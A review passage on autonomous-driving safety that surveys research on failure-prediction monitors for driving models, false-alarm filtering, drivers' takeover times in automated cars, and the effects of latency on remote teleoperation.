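*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested whether unfamiliar scenes lead to bad driving plans. The study used VAD, a research model that plans a path from camera images, on 5,119 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. A plan counted as a failure if it averaged more than 2 meters from the human driver's path over three seconds, or would have caused a collision that the human avoided. By this definition, 31% of the plans failed.

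Distance from the training data predicted these failures little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53. A learned predictor that read VAD's internal planning values reached 0.84. Another reached 0.90 using only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path, so a useful monitor may not need access to the network's internals.

Unfamiliarity sometimes predicts errors. For a different model, which draws lane maps, distance from the training data predicted errors with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But a car that requested help whenever a scene looked unusual could do so in many scenes it would handle well, and fail to do so in ordinary-looking scenes where its plan was bad.

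The 0.90 should also be read with caution because the car never carried out VAD's plans, and a plan that is merely slower than the human's driving can count as a failure. Some of the predictors' success came from recognizing turns, where errors are common. When the comparison covered only sharp curves, every predictor was close to chance at identifying errors in the car's final heading.

### Warnings before simulated crashes

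A better test is to let the software drive and wait for it to fail. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, did this with three research driving models in the CARLA driving simulator. They recorded each model's internal computations on 132 routes and used them to train a small failure predictor for that model, which they tuned on 44 more routes and tested on another 44. They counted collisions, running a red light or stop sign, and leaving the route as failures.

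The table shows the results with the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless frames. A warning counted only if it came in the last two seconds before a failure. The last column is the average lead divided by the share of failures caught.

| Driving model | AUROC | Failures caught | Average lead, counting misses as zero | Average lead when caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.83 | 50% | 0.70 s | 1.4 s |
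| UniAD | 0.87 | 73% | 1.12 s | 1.6 s |
| VAD | 0.85 | 71% | 1.23 s | 1.7 s |

These rankings are good, but the warnings come too late for a person to act on. A driver with an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would respond after the crash, and a remote operator would respond even later. The warning is more useful to the car, since firm braking from 30 mph adds only 1.1 seconds to the time the car needs. Braking from 65 mph adds 2.4 seconds, so even automatic braking would often come too late at that speed.

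Liang and colleagues chose these thresholds on the test routes, which inflates the results. With thresholds fixed beforehand, their learned predictor caught 44% of DriveTransformer's failures. A much simpler check of whether recent plans and controls were consistent caught 60%, with slightly fewer false alarms. The learned predictor caught more failures than the simpler check on the other two models.

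Very accurate warnings tend to come very late. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a network that generates possible continuations of a driving video. Half a second before real accidents, which is too late for any person to use a warning, 86% of its continuations contained a collision, compared with 8% for clips that did not end in a collision.

Vision-language models have so far had a worse trade-off between misses and false alarms. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew a car's planned path on its front camera image and used two models to classify the path as safe or unsafe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds in the CARLA simulator caused a collision. Across 15,321 frames from scenarios kept out of the calibration data, one model flagged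 4.6% of the unsafe paths and the other flagged 39.1%.

The researchers then adjusted the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labeled examples to limit the share of unsafe paths that the monitors miss, here to 10%. Detection rose to 89.6% and 88.4%, but the monitors also flagged 51.8% and 44.5% of the safe frames. The method guarantees that limit only when new scenes are statistically similar to the labeled examples, which out-of-distribution scenes by definition are not.

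### False alarms and filtering

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can be unusable at the speed at which cars process images. Suppose a detector checks 10 frames a second and wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames. It then produces

10 × 3,600 × 0.01 = 360 alarms an hour

or one every ten seconds. If each alarm took a remote agent 30 seconds, a single car would keep three agents busy. If the car really needed help once every ten hours, it would raise 3,600 false alarms for each real one. The 5% rate in Liang and colleagues' experiment, at 20 frames a second, would mean about 3,600 flagged frames in every hour of harmless driving, although many would be neighbors and belong to the same alarm.

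People stop taking such alarms seriously. Research on robots that ask people for help, including *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), describes the same dilemma, in which too many requests cause alert fatigue and too few leave the robot stuck.

The standard remedy is to wait for more evidence, for example by requiring the detector to flag three frames in a row. If its errors were independent, this would cut false alarms to about one every 28 hours. Real errors are not independent, because a shadow that causes a false detection in one frame is usually still there in the next, so the filter removes brief errors much better than persistent ones. It can also suppress real warnings. If a detector catches a hazard in 80% of frames, and its misses are independent, it will flag three particular frames in a row only 51% of the time.

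Waiting for more frames also reduces warning time. Three frames span 0.2 seconds and ten span 0.9 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels 26 meters.

A more efficient filter adds up evidence of varying strength. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, use a running total called CUSUM. At each step t, the software compares where it predicted other road users would go with where they went, and updates the total:

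Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[g(eₜ) / f(eₜ)])

The prediction error is eₜ, f(eₜ) is how likely an error of that size is in familiar traffic, and g(eₜ) is how likely it is in unfamiliar traffic. Errors more likely in familiar traffic lower the total toward zero, while errors more likely in unfamiliar traffic raise it. The system gives a warning when the total crosses a threshold, which can happen quickly after a few large errors but takes longer with small ones.

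Guo and Su's version adjusts the threshold to how predictable the traffic is. In simulated sequences that switched between easy and difficult traffic, it took 11.2 steps to detect a change, compared with 18.7 for a single threshold, and raised a false alarm about every 2,200 steps. At ten steps a second, that would be a delay of 1.1 seconds and about 16 false alarms an hour. That delay would use up most of the 1.4 to 1.7 seconds of warning that Liang and colleagues' predictors gave. In another comparison, the delay grew from 8.2 steps to 12.4 when the detector had no advance description of unfamiliar errors, as would realistically happen in a situation that nobody foresaw.

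### Predicting takeovers on real roads

Detectors face a stricter test on public roads, where most driving is uneventful. *BATON* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assembled 162 hours of driving by 150 people in cars with driver assistance (Level 2), including 1,793 occasions when the driver took back control. At one false alarm an hour, the best model detected 28% of these takeovers, mostly by using signals that the driver had begun to brake or steer. When the researchers hid those signals and cut off the data at least a second before the driver acted, detection fell to 2% or less.

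These results are a reason not to count a disengagement as predicted if the model's prediction came after the driver had already moved. They do not measure how well a system can predict its own failures, because drivers also take over to leave the highway or just because they want to.

Wang and colleagues also examined a predictor in actual use. Openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, continually estimates the chance that it will disengage. On a precision-based score where random guessing would get 0.12, openpilot's predictor scored 0.29 and a simple model trained on the car's signals scored 0.77. Only five test routes had the necessary data, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

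More elaborate models do not always help. *TriDrive* (2026) reports a test of predicting the moments when a distracted driver needs to start paying attention to the road. At 20 alerts an hour, a learned forecast caught 13.0% of these moments at least a second early, compared with 12.9% for a rule based on time to collision.

### Confident and wrong

A car can drive into something that its software has detected. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) found that the research model DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its crashes in a simulated collision test. A detector of unfamiliar objects would probably not have raised an alarm, because the object was an ordinary vehicle and the error was in the model's plan.

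In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) traced failures to avoid obstacles inside Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. A simple decoder could detect from the model's internal numbers whether an obstacle stood in the lane, with an AUROC of 0.998, yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle. In 13 of 24 simulated scenes that required braking for a stopped car, the model slowed down but still hit the car.

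The model's written reasoning was a poor guide to its driving. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of written explanations calling for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the distance the model planned to travel changed by only 0.41 meters. A supervisor who read only the explanation would have expected the car to stop. The plans depended mainly on how fast the car had been going.

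This failure was detectable because the network already contained the evidence. When Cercola and colleagues supplied the obstacle's exact position and used it to steer planning, the collisions in those 24 scenes disappeared. A separate monitor could use the same internal evidence to brake or request help. Failures are harder to detect when the evidence is missing or the software has misunderstood it, as with the fire hose.

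Adejumo and colleagues tried to catch both kinds of error with a monitor that compares what a scene requires with what the car does. They generated 315 short videos and used 235 in their main test. Some showed a car reacting to a harmless object, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard, and others showed a car ignoring a real hazard. One version of the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 ignored hazards, the errors for which a car would never request help. It took a median of 46.9 seconds per video, so in its present form it is too slow to intervene during a drive, though it suits reviewing recorded ones.

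Cars already on sale can also fail to report trouble. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied lane keeping assistance in 13 vehicle models over about 11 hours of real driving. It compared the dashboard's lane status with an independent camera system and the driver's steering. The dashboard reported a lost lane in only an estimated 47% of the seconds when the markings were hard to detect. When the driver was not in control and the dashboard did not report a lost lane despite the independent system's low confidence, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when the two systems agreed.

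Yang and colleagues could not see what the cars' software detected, so they had to infer when the markings were hard to detect. They also studied driver assistance systems, not automated driving systems (ADS). Still, the three manufacturers differed widely in how often their cars reported a lost lane, which suggests that some of the missing reports result from design choices that manufacturers could change.

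### From benchmarks to fleets

Robotaxi companies publish very little about how their cars detect trouble, so these percentages cannot be applied to a Waymo or Zoox car. The research models drive much worse. DiffusionDrive had a collision rate of 37.5% in the simulated test, although that test was designed to provoke crashes. Commercial fleets also have more sensors, detailed maps and far more data on their own failures, and their detectors may be considerably better.

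However, better driving makes failures rarer, which makes them harder to detect. Engineers have fewer examples for training a predictor, and a fixed false-alarm rate produces more false alarms for each real problem. Engineers may also need to adjust thresholds when a service expands. In *WZPlanner* (2026), a model trained in simulation almost stopped detecting work zones in an unfamiliar simulated town. Lowering its confidence threshold from 0.30 to 0.03 raised its detection score from 0.08 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liang and colleagues' thresholds worked better on new routes, where false-alarm rates ranged from 2.7% to 6.4%.

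Companies can set a rule that certain types of scene require a human opinion, however confident the software is, instead of relying on a general detector of unfamiliar situations. Waymo's confirmation check at dark traffic signals could follow from such a rule. These rules are probably more dependable than any of the scores above, but only for situations that someone has anticipated and that the software identifies correctly.

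To estimate how often a fleet's vehicles fail without requesting help, a company would have to search its records for crashes, violations and near misses and report how many had no request for help beforehand. It cannot get this estimate from counts of requests or remote assistance stops.

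## Experiments with drivers asked to take over

When software detects a problem in time and issues a takeover request, the driver still has to look up, work out what is happening and act. Researchers have timed drivers doing this in well over a hundred experiments, almost all in simulators. Fewer experiments have tested the harder case, in which the automation reaches its limit without issuing a request.

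### The standard experiment

Many later researchers borrowed from an experiment that Gold, Damböck and colleagues describe in *Take over!* (2013). Gold's team put 32 BMW employees in a full-size car body on a moving platform, facing a wide projection of the road. The simulated car drove itself at 120 km/h (75 mph) along a three-lane motorway while the participants worked on a visually demanding task on a screen. The team had told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it asked them to take over.

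After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash blocking the right-hand lane. At the same moment, the automated car signaled the driver to take over with a tone and a dashboard icon. Half of the drivers had five seconds before they would reach the crash, and the other half had seven. A separate group drove the same route by hand and got no warning.

Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. Gold and colleagues counted steering once the wheel had turned 2 degrees, and braking once the pedal had reached 10% of its travel, because smaller movements usually just steady the car. Others have adopted these thresholds, but *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (2026) measures the time until the driver presses a "takeover" button, which requires no steering or braking.

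| Average result | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after the request | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers with less time acted sooner but generally drove worse. They braked more and checked their mirrors less, and three of them stopped needlessly or swerved onto the hard shoulder. A driver who began braking after 2.06 seconds was 98 meters from the crash and needed 93 meters to stop at 6 m/s², which left a margin of only 5 meters.

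Two extra seconds helped only partly, because drivers who had them took about one second longer to first touch the brake. Few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, and Gold and colleagues warn that they could have hit a car in the blind spot. The experiment was also small, with 15 drivers in one group and 13 in the other after the researchers excluded four people who had noticed the crash scene early. The difference in peak acceleration between the two groups was not statistically significant. The contrast with manual driving was much clearer.

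### From 0.69 to 19.79 seconds

The 2.72-second takeover time used in the earlier timing calculations comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019). It is the mean of 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Those averages ranged from 0.69 seconds to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Because the situations varied so much, engineers should not treat the mean as the time a typical driver needs.

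To find out what causes the differences, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| A device held in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| A visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| A second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
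| A sound instead of a purely visual warning | −1.41 s |

The estimates for traffic and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, although some of the studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover time reflects motivation as much as ability, since drivers with time to spare use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. If so, a long takeover time is not by itself a sign of trouble. But a driver holding a phone has to put it down and reach for the wheel however urgent the situation is.

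Most of these experiments put a hazard in the road, but a Level 3 driver will more often get a request for a routine reason, such as an approaching exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested this kind of request with 26 drivers who either watched the system or read a newspaper. Reading made them slower and their times more variable. In a companion paper, *Transition to Manual*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) report a median of 4.56 seconds and a range of 1.97 to 25.75 seconds for 26 drivers in their university's simulator. The instructions told drivers to take over only when they felt it was safe, and the clock ran until they pressed a button on the center display. The 25.75 seconds shows how late a driver may respond to a request that doesn't seem urgent, but not how long that driver would have taken in an emergency, since nobody had a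 reason to hurry.

Drivers take over more slowly in traffic because they have to find out what is around them before they can choose a maneuver. Körber and colleagues measured this in 2016, giving drivers seven seconds to take over at 120 km/h. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026), a review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint in *Human Factors*, gives the drivers' average times in seconds.

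| Traffic density | Younger drivers | Younger, on the phone | Older drivers | Older, on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.58 | 2.76 | 2.41 | 2.62 |
| Medium | 3.32 | 3.70 | 3.41 | 3.25 |
| High | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.56 |

The delay in taking over increases mostly between low and medium traffic, and adding more cars after that makes little difference. Age again has little effect. A phone conversation usually adds less delay than traffic does, perhaps because drivers can still look at the road.

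### Why the slowest drivers matter most

A car that allows enough time for the average driver may give about half of all drivers too little. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports its researchers' advice to design for the range of takeover times as well as the average. The range is lopsided because nobody can respond in much less than a second, but some people take many times longer than average.

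A small shift in the average can therefore hide a large change among the slowest. Suppose that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for reaction times. The share of drivers who take longer than b seconds is then

P(T > b) = 1 − Φ((ln b − μ) / σ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of takeover time, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Körber's averages for younger drivers without a phone, with their standard deviations of 0.97 and 1.17 seconds, imply that 2.3% would take longer than five seconds in low traffic and 10.6% in high traffic. The average rises by just over a third, but the share of slow drivers rises almost fivefold. With a seven-second budget, these drivers have at most two seconds left, or 67 meters at 120 km/h. That is too short to stop with firm braking, so they have to steer, in traffic they have barely looked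 at.

Zhang and colleagues found that the average takeover time and its standard deviation rise together, with a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slow drivers on average usually also make their times vary more. But they warn against using their results to set a safe time budget, because crashes may come from extreme cases that the published averages leave out, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Researchers excluded participants who never responded because they had no takeover time to report, so the averages make drivers look faster than they were.

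### Quick responses and good ones

Drivers can put their hands on the wheel before they understand the scene. Liang and colleagues' review cites evidence that drivers take about the same time to get their hands and feet ready in different scenarios, probably because the movement is largely a reflex. The review therefore counts only conscious steering or braking as a takeover. But a conscious response can still be wrong. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, some drivers stopped on a motorway when they didn't need to.

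Researchers judge the quality of a takeover in several ways. They record collisions, mirror checks, the largest steering angle and how well the car keeps its lane. Gold and colleagues combined braking and cornering into one figure,

a = √(a²_long + a²_lat)

where a_long is the acceleration along the road and a_lat is the acceleration across it. On a dry road, tires usually start to lose their grip at around 10 m/s². The average peak of 6.8 m/s² in the five-second group was thus about two-thirds of the way to a skid, for a lane change that manual drivers made at less than half that figure.

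Another popular measure is the smallest time to collision during the maneuver. A larger value should mean more safety, but a driver can achieve it by braking abruptly, which is unpleasant for passengers and dangerous for whoever is behind. In their review, Liang and colleagues count 38 indicators of takeover outcomes, find no agreed standard, and warn that studies using different indicators can reach opposite conclusions. A carmaker free to choose its own indicator could probably find one on which its system did well.

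Measuring only takeover time can also miss a warning's benefits. Zhang and colleagues found that warnings indicating the hazard's location did not shorten takeover time, but they may still help the driver choose the right maneuver.

The takeover continues after the driver's first input. Schwarz, discussing earlier research on takeover requests, cites data suggesting that drivers may need about 15 seconds to regain control from a highly automated car and up to 40 seconds to stabilize it completely. If that is right, an average of 2.72 seconds covers only the start of the takeover, and drivers may still drive badly for half a minute after they have "taken over".

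### When no request comes

Level 2 drivers have to notice many problems without a warning, and unrecognized failures could put Level 3 drivers in the same position. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments in which a total of 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable system for half an hour before an object appeared in their lane. In the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking straight at it. A later paper by some of the same researchers rounds this share up to "one-third".

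That later paper, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues' *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), describes the experiment. Participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 near Gothenburg, Sweden, following another car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). A safety driver in the back seat helped to simulate the automation. The object was either a garbage bag or an inflatable car. Participants could first see it from about 11 seconds away, as they came over a crest. The car in front then hid it until swerving aside when the test car was about three seconds from the object. The test car did not brake or give any warning. To stop in time from 70 km/h, a driver braking at 6 m/s² would have had to start within about 1.4 seconds, though drivers could also steer around the object.

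The researchers had told participants to supervise at all times and given examples of what the system could not handle, including objects in the lane. Sixty of the 76 had received this as classroom training. Participants also got reminders when they looked away too often or for too long, and 30 had to keep their hands on the wheel. Holding the wheel did not prevent crashes or lead to earlier responses, and some drivers hit the object without ever reaching for the wheel.

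Of the drivers who crashed, 95% reported afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with the object. Only drivers who reported high trust in the system crashed, but they gave these ratings after the event, and a driver who has just crashed may prefer to say that they trusted the system than that they froze. The eye-tracking and interview results are not fully consistent on how attentive these drivers were. All of them were looking at the object at the end, but a further analysis cited by Pipkorn and colleagues found that 70% had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour.

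These results weaken the case for relying on cameras that check whether a driver's eyes are on the road. They can detect that a driver is reading or asleep, but not whether a driver watching a garbage bag approach intends to respond. Victor and colleagues conclude that carmakers should either build automation that does not depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge.

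Drivers had similar problems in simulator studies of Level 2 driving. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023), a system reached its steering limit in a curve, and all 32 participants drifted into the oncoming lane. They lost time getting their hands to the wheel, and their steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds. In a second test, the car braked for no reason, and 25 of the 32 failed to override it with the accelerator, although half had received the kind of explanation found in a car manual. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) reports that drivers supervising a hands-off system responded to hazards later, and with less time to collision, than when they drove themselves.

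Some takeover requests come too late to be much help. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real vehicles and found that they asked the driver to take over only 0.47 to 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, while the average takeover time is about five times as long. *It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) found that earlier requests led to safer responses.

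### Too little time and too much

A vehicle can ask its driver to take over too early. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and concluded that the quality of a takeover first improves as drivers are given more time, then levels off and slowly declines. Drivers with too little time overreact or crash, while those with too much may see no reason for the request and ignore it as a false alarm. The right amount of time also depends on speed. The review cites an experiment in which seven seconds suited speeds of 100 to 130 km/h but was too long at 80 km/h.

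The lower end of this curve has much better support than the upper end. Liang and colleagues list 11 studies that recommend budgets, mostly between 5 and 15 seconds. In eight of them, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so their results could not have shown that a budget was too long. In one study that tested budgets of up to 60 seconds, ten seconds was considered acceptable. In another, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues present the curve as a qualitative sketch and leave measuring it to future experiments.

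They propose replacing the fixed budget with an adaptive one:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The car would predict how long this driver will need to take over in the current traffic, using, for example, cameras that track the driver's gaze and sensors that detect hands on the wheel. The buffer then gives the driver time to carry out the maneuver and allows for errors in the prediction. In the studies Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. On these figures, most of a good time budget comes after the driver has taken over, when most experiments have stopped measuring.

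An adaptive budget can help only with problems known well in advance, such as a motorway exit, and Liang and colleagues accept that the approach is mainly for non-urgent situations.

### A test of adaptive budgets

After releasing an early version of the review in 2025, the same three researchers tested the idea in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, 57 drivers each took over nine times at 100 km/h (62 mph) to avoid a collision scene ahead. The traffic and the difficulty of a memory task varied, but the time budget was always seven seconds. After each takeover, drivers said how much more or less time they would have liked.

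Nobody crashed, but denser traffic led to harder braking, sharper steering and a stronger sense of risk. Most drivers wanted more than seven seconds. Their preferences fitted the line

preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

By this formula, the ten-second minimum in UN Regulation 157 would suit a driver who takes about 4.5 seconds to respond.

Liang and colleagues also report that safety and comfort were best with buffers of five to six seconds. But the time budget was fixed at seven seconds, so only drivers who took over within one to two seconds had buffers that long. These drivers may have been more skilled or more alert, and giving slower drivers the same buffer might not produce the same result. The experiment also could not include buffers longer than about six seconds, so it cannot show that more time stops helping.

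The researchers derived a rule from the drivers' preferences. The car adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to three seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. The rule matched what drivers wanted with 13% less error on average than a fixed seven seconds. But seven seconds is easy to beat because most drivers wanted longer, and a fixed nine seconds might have done well too. The rule can also give a slower driver less time. A driver predicted to need 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds in total, while one predicted to need 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4. A real system would have to smooth this out.

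No driver in the experiment was given an adaptive time budget. The results support the view that one fixed budget does not suit everyone, but they don't show that a car can predict takeover times well enough for an adaptive budget to work better on the road.

Other researchers have tried to prepare drivers before the takeover request. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) released a peppermint scent either together with an audible request or three seconds before it. Their 18 participants had been through 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving. Technical problems left only 33 of the 54 planned trials. Drivers reported noticing the scent in 8 of 13 trials when it came with the sound, but in only 2 of 8 when it came first. The researchers rightly decline to say which timing works better, but a scent that most drivers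 miss when it comes first is a poor early warning.

### Simulators, practice and small samples

Drivers in a simulator know that they cannot get hurt, which may make them slower to respond. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton compared their simulator with a Tesla Model S running Autopilot on British motorways. The 12 drivers in the Tesla took a median of 3.08 seconds to take over, about a third less than the drivers in the simulator. The controls probably explain some of this gap, because drivers could take over the Tesla by braking, steering or pushing a stalk, while those in the simulator had to find a button on a screen. The Tesla drivers had also completed extra training, for insurance reasons.

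Eriksson and colleagues found a strong correlation between the simulator times and the road times, and concluded that simulators reproduce relative differences well. But they had sorted both sets from fastest to slowest before comparing them, and any two lists sorted this way rise together. The correlation shows that the times have a similar spread, but it does not show that whatever slows drivers in a simulator also slows them on the road. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues write in *Automation Aftereffects* that nobody yet knows how far simulator findings about driving after automation apply to real roads. Their own test-track study had 17 participants.

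Participants also expect to take over, because that is what they came to do. Of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, 92 tested the same people in several conditions, and people take over about one second faster the second time. Eriksson and colleagues' Tesla drivers got a new instruction every 30 to 45 seconds. An owner who has used a Level 3 system for months without an urgent request is in a very different state of mind, which an experiment lasting an afternoon cannot recreate. Expectation and practice therefore probably make most laboratory takeover times too short, even if the simulator itself slows people down.

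Small samples make it hard to estimate how often rare failures happen. Liang and colleagues' 57 drivers completed 513 takeovers without a crash. Even if each takeover were independent of the others, the true crash rate could still be as high as one in 170 takeovers, at the 95% confidence level. Zhang and colleagues suggest that real accidents may come from takeover times beyond the 99.999th percentile. Researchers would need about 100,000 takeovers to expect to see one of these, roughly 200 times as many as Liang and colleagues recorded.

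## Experiments with remote operators

A remote driver sees the road a fraction of a second late, and steering commands take another fraction of a second to reach the car. *Teleoperation* (2019), by Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues, tested the effect of such delays on 28 people who drove a simulated car through several scenarios. Delay made their driving worse, and they lost confidence in remote driving as the study went on. The experiment is often cited as evidence that remote driving becomes dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds.

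Driving had already deteriorated at a delay of 300 milliseconds, so that figure makes a poor safety limit. The result does not show that 250 milliseconds is safe, and worse driving in a simulator cannot be converted into a crash rate. The 300-millisecond figure is closest to round-trip latency on a real road, because a driver feels the whole delay between turning the wheel and seeing the car respond. The figures that companies gave Senator Markey are for one-way latency, so they are not directly comparable.

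Researchers disagree about how variable delays affect remote driving. In Neumeier's experiment, variable latency did not consistently make driving worse. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which drivers coped better with small, steady delays than with highly variable ones. Both findings could be right. A delay that jumps between 50 and 300 milliseconds may do less harm on average than a constant 300 milliseconds but still leave the driver helpless during the worst half-second, which a median latency would not show.

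The car itself can also add to the delay. In a test drive over 5G, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) found that the car's steering could lag behind the operator's by up to 750 milliseconds, partly because the steering system was slow. The researchers considered the car safe to drive remotely below 20 km/h (12 mph), a speed at which it travels about 4 meters in that time. They based this engineering judgment on about 250 seconds of recorded steering and did not count drivers' errors.

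Video usually takes longer to reach the operator than commands take to reach the vehicle, because video contains far more data. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) measured delays of about 300 milliseconds from vehicle to operator and 100 milliseconds back. To test harder conditions, the researchers raised the command delay to as much as 500 milliseconds. They used human drivers here because their earlier simulations had replaced the driver with a simple control formula, which cannot anticipate or adapt as a person does.

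### Why delay makes a driver overshoot

Suppose a car has drifted left in its lane and the remote driver steers right. When the car reaches the center, the delayed video still shows it on the left, so the driver keeps steering right. At a sideways speed of half a meter per second, the car moves 20 centimeters past the center during a round-trip delay of 400 milliseconds, and the driver then has to steer back to the left.

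A simple model shows how delay limits the driver. Let y be the car's distance from the center of the lane, and suppose that the driver moves the car back at a speed proportional to the error they can see:

dy/dt = −k × y(t − T)

Here k is how strongly the driver corrects, and T is the total delay, including the driver's own reaction time. The car returns to the center without overshooting only if k × T is no more than 1/e, or about 0.37. Above that value the car swings from side to side, and above π/2, or about 1.57, each swing is larger than the last.

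If a driver has a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a k of 0.7 per second, the product of the two is 0.35 in an ordinary car, so there is no overshoot. Another 0.3 seconds of latency raises the product to 0.56, and the same steering habit makes the car weave. Correcting about a third more gently prevents this, but the car then takes longer to return to its lane. Real cars are harder to control than this model because steering changes a car's direction first and its position afterwards.

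### Predicting the car, or sending it a path

A predictive display draws the car where it will be when the next command arrives. At 30 mph, with a round trip of 400 milliseconds, that is about 5 meters ahead of where the latest picture shows it. The computer calculates this position from the car's speed and the commands already on their way. It can't do the same for a child who has just stepped off the curb, so the display helps operators much more with steering than with reacting to unexpected events.

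*Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) tested a related method with nine people, who each drove 11 simulated tasks three times. All had some experience driving in a virtual environment, but none had driven remotely with a delay. A run counted as valid only if the car did not roll over, spend five seconds off the road or average less than 18 km/h. Such rules make the remaining runs easier to compare, but they discard the worst failures and can make a delayed car look more controllable than it was.

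Another solution is to send the car a path, which it follows using its own sensors, so the network no longer delays each steering correction. Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, found only one earlier study, a simulation, that compared this with direct steering. Sending paths worked better with latency and on slippery roads but took longer.

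In *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?*, Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer (2024) asked seven teleoperation experts to drive a one-tenth scale car around a 30-meter course marked out with foam cubes. With a steering wheel, the experts controlled direction and speed together. With a mouse or touchscreen, they first clicked a path on a map and then controlled only the speed. They finished sooner with the wheel but preferred setting the path separately from the speed. Nobody hit anything with either method.

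Setting a path in advance also has a safety advantage, because a car that loses its connection can follow the path to a stop. But on a busy street, a path can become outdated within a second or two, while the car is still following it. This could not happen on the course, because nothing there moved and the researchers had mapped it beforehand.

### What a remote operator cannot see, hear or feel

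Even with no delay, a remote operator has less information than a driver in the car. A flat picture gives weaker cues to distance, and a screen conveys none of the forces that tell a driver how hard the car is braking. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that standard accounts of driving overlook this difference. "Situation awareness" means a person's understanding of what is around the vehicle, what is happening and what may happen next.

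*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) recommends asking remote drivers specifically about the slope of the road and the car's speed, which people in a car partly feel through their bodies. The usual way to test situation awareness is to interrupt the drive and ask the driver questions, which is feasible on a closed course but not in traffic. For public roads, the paper suggests tracking the driver's eyes or having an observer rate the driver's awareness.

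In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021), ten people watched eight videos of British roads. When each video stopped, they described what was happening and what might happen next. Their answers mixed description and prediction freely, which suggests that, contrary to what some theories imply, people do not work out a scene before they predict its future. A quiz with separate questions for each stage may therefore miss part of what an operator knows.

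The researchers removed the sound from these videos because not every participant would have had it switched on. Their preliminary tests had suggested that road noise helps people judge speed, so an operator watching a silent video feed may lose a useful cue, though the experiment did not measure how much this matters.

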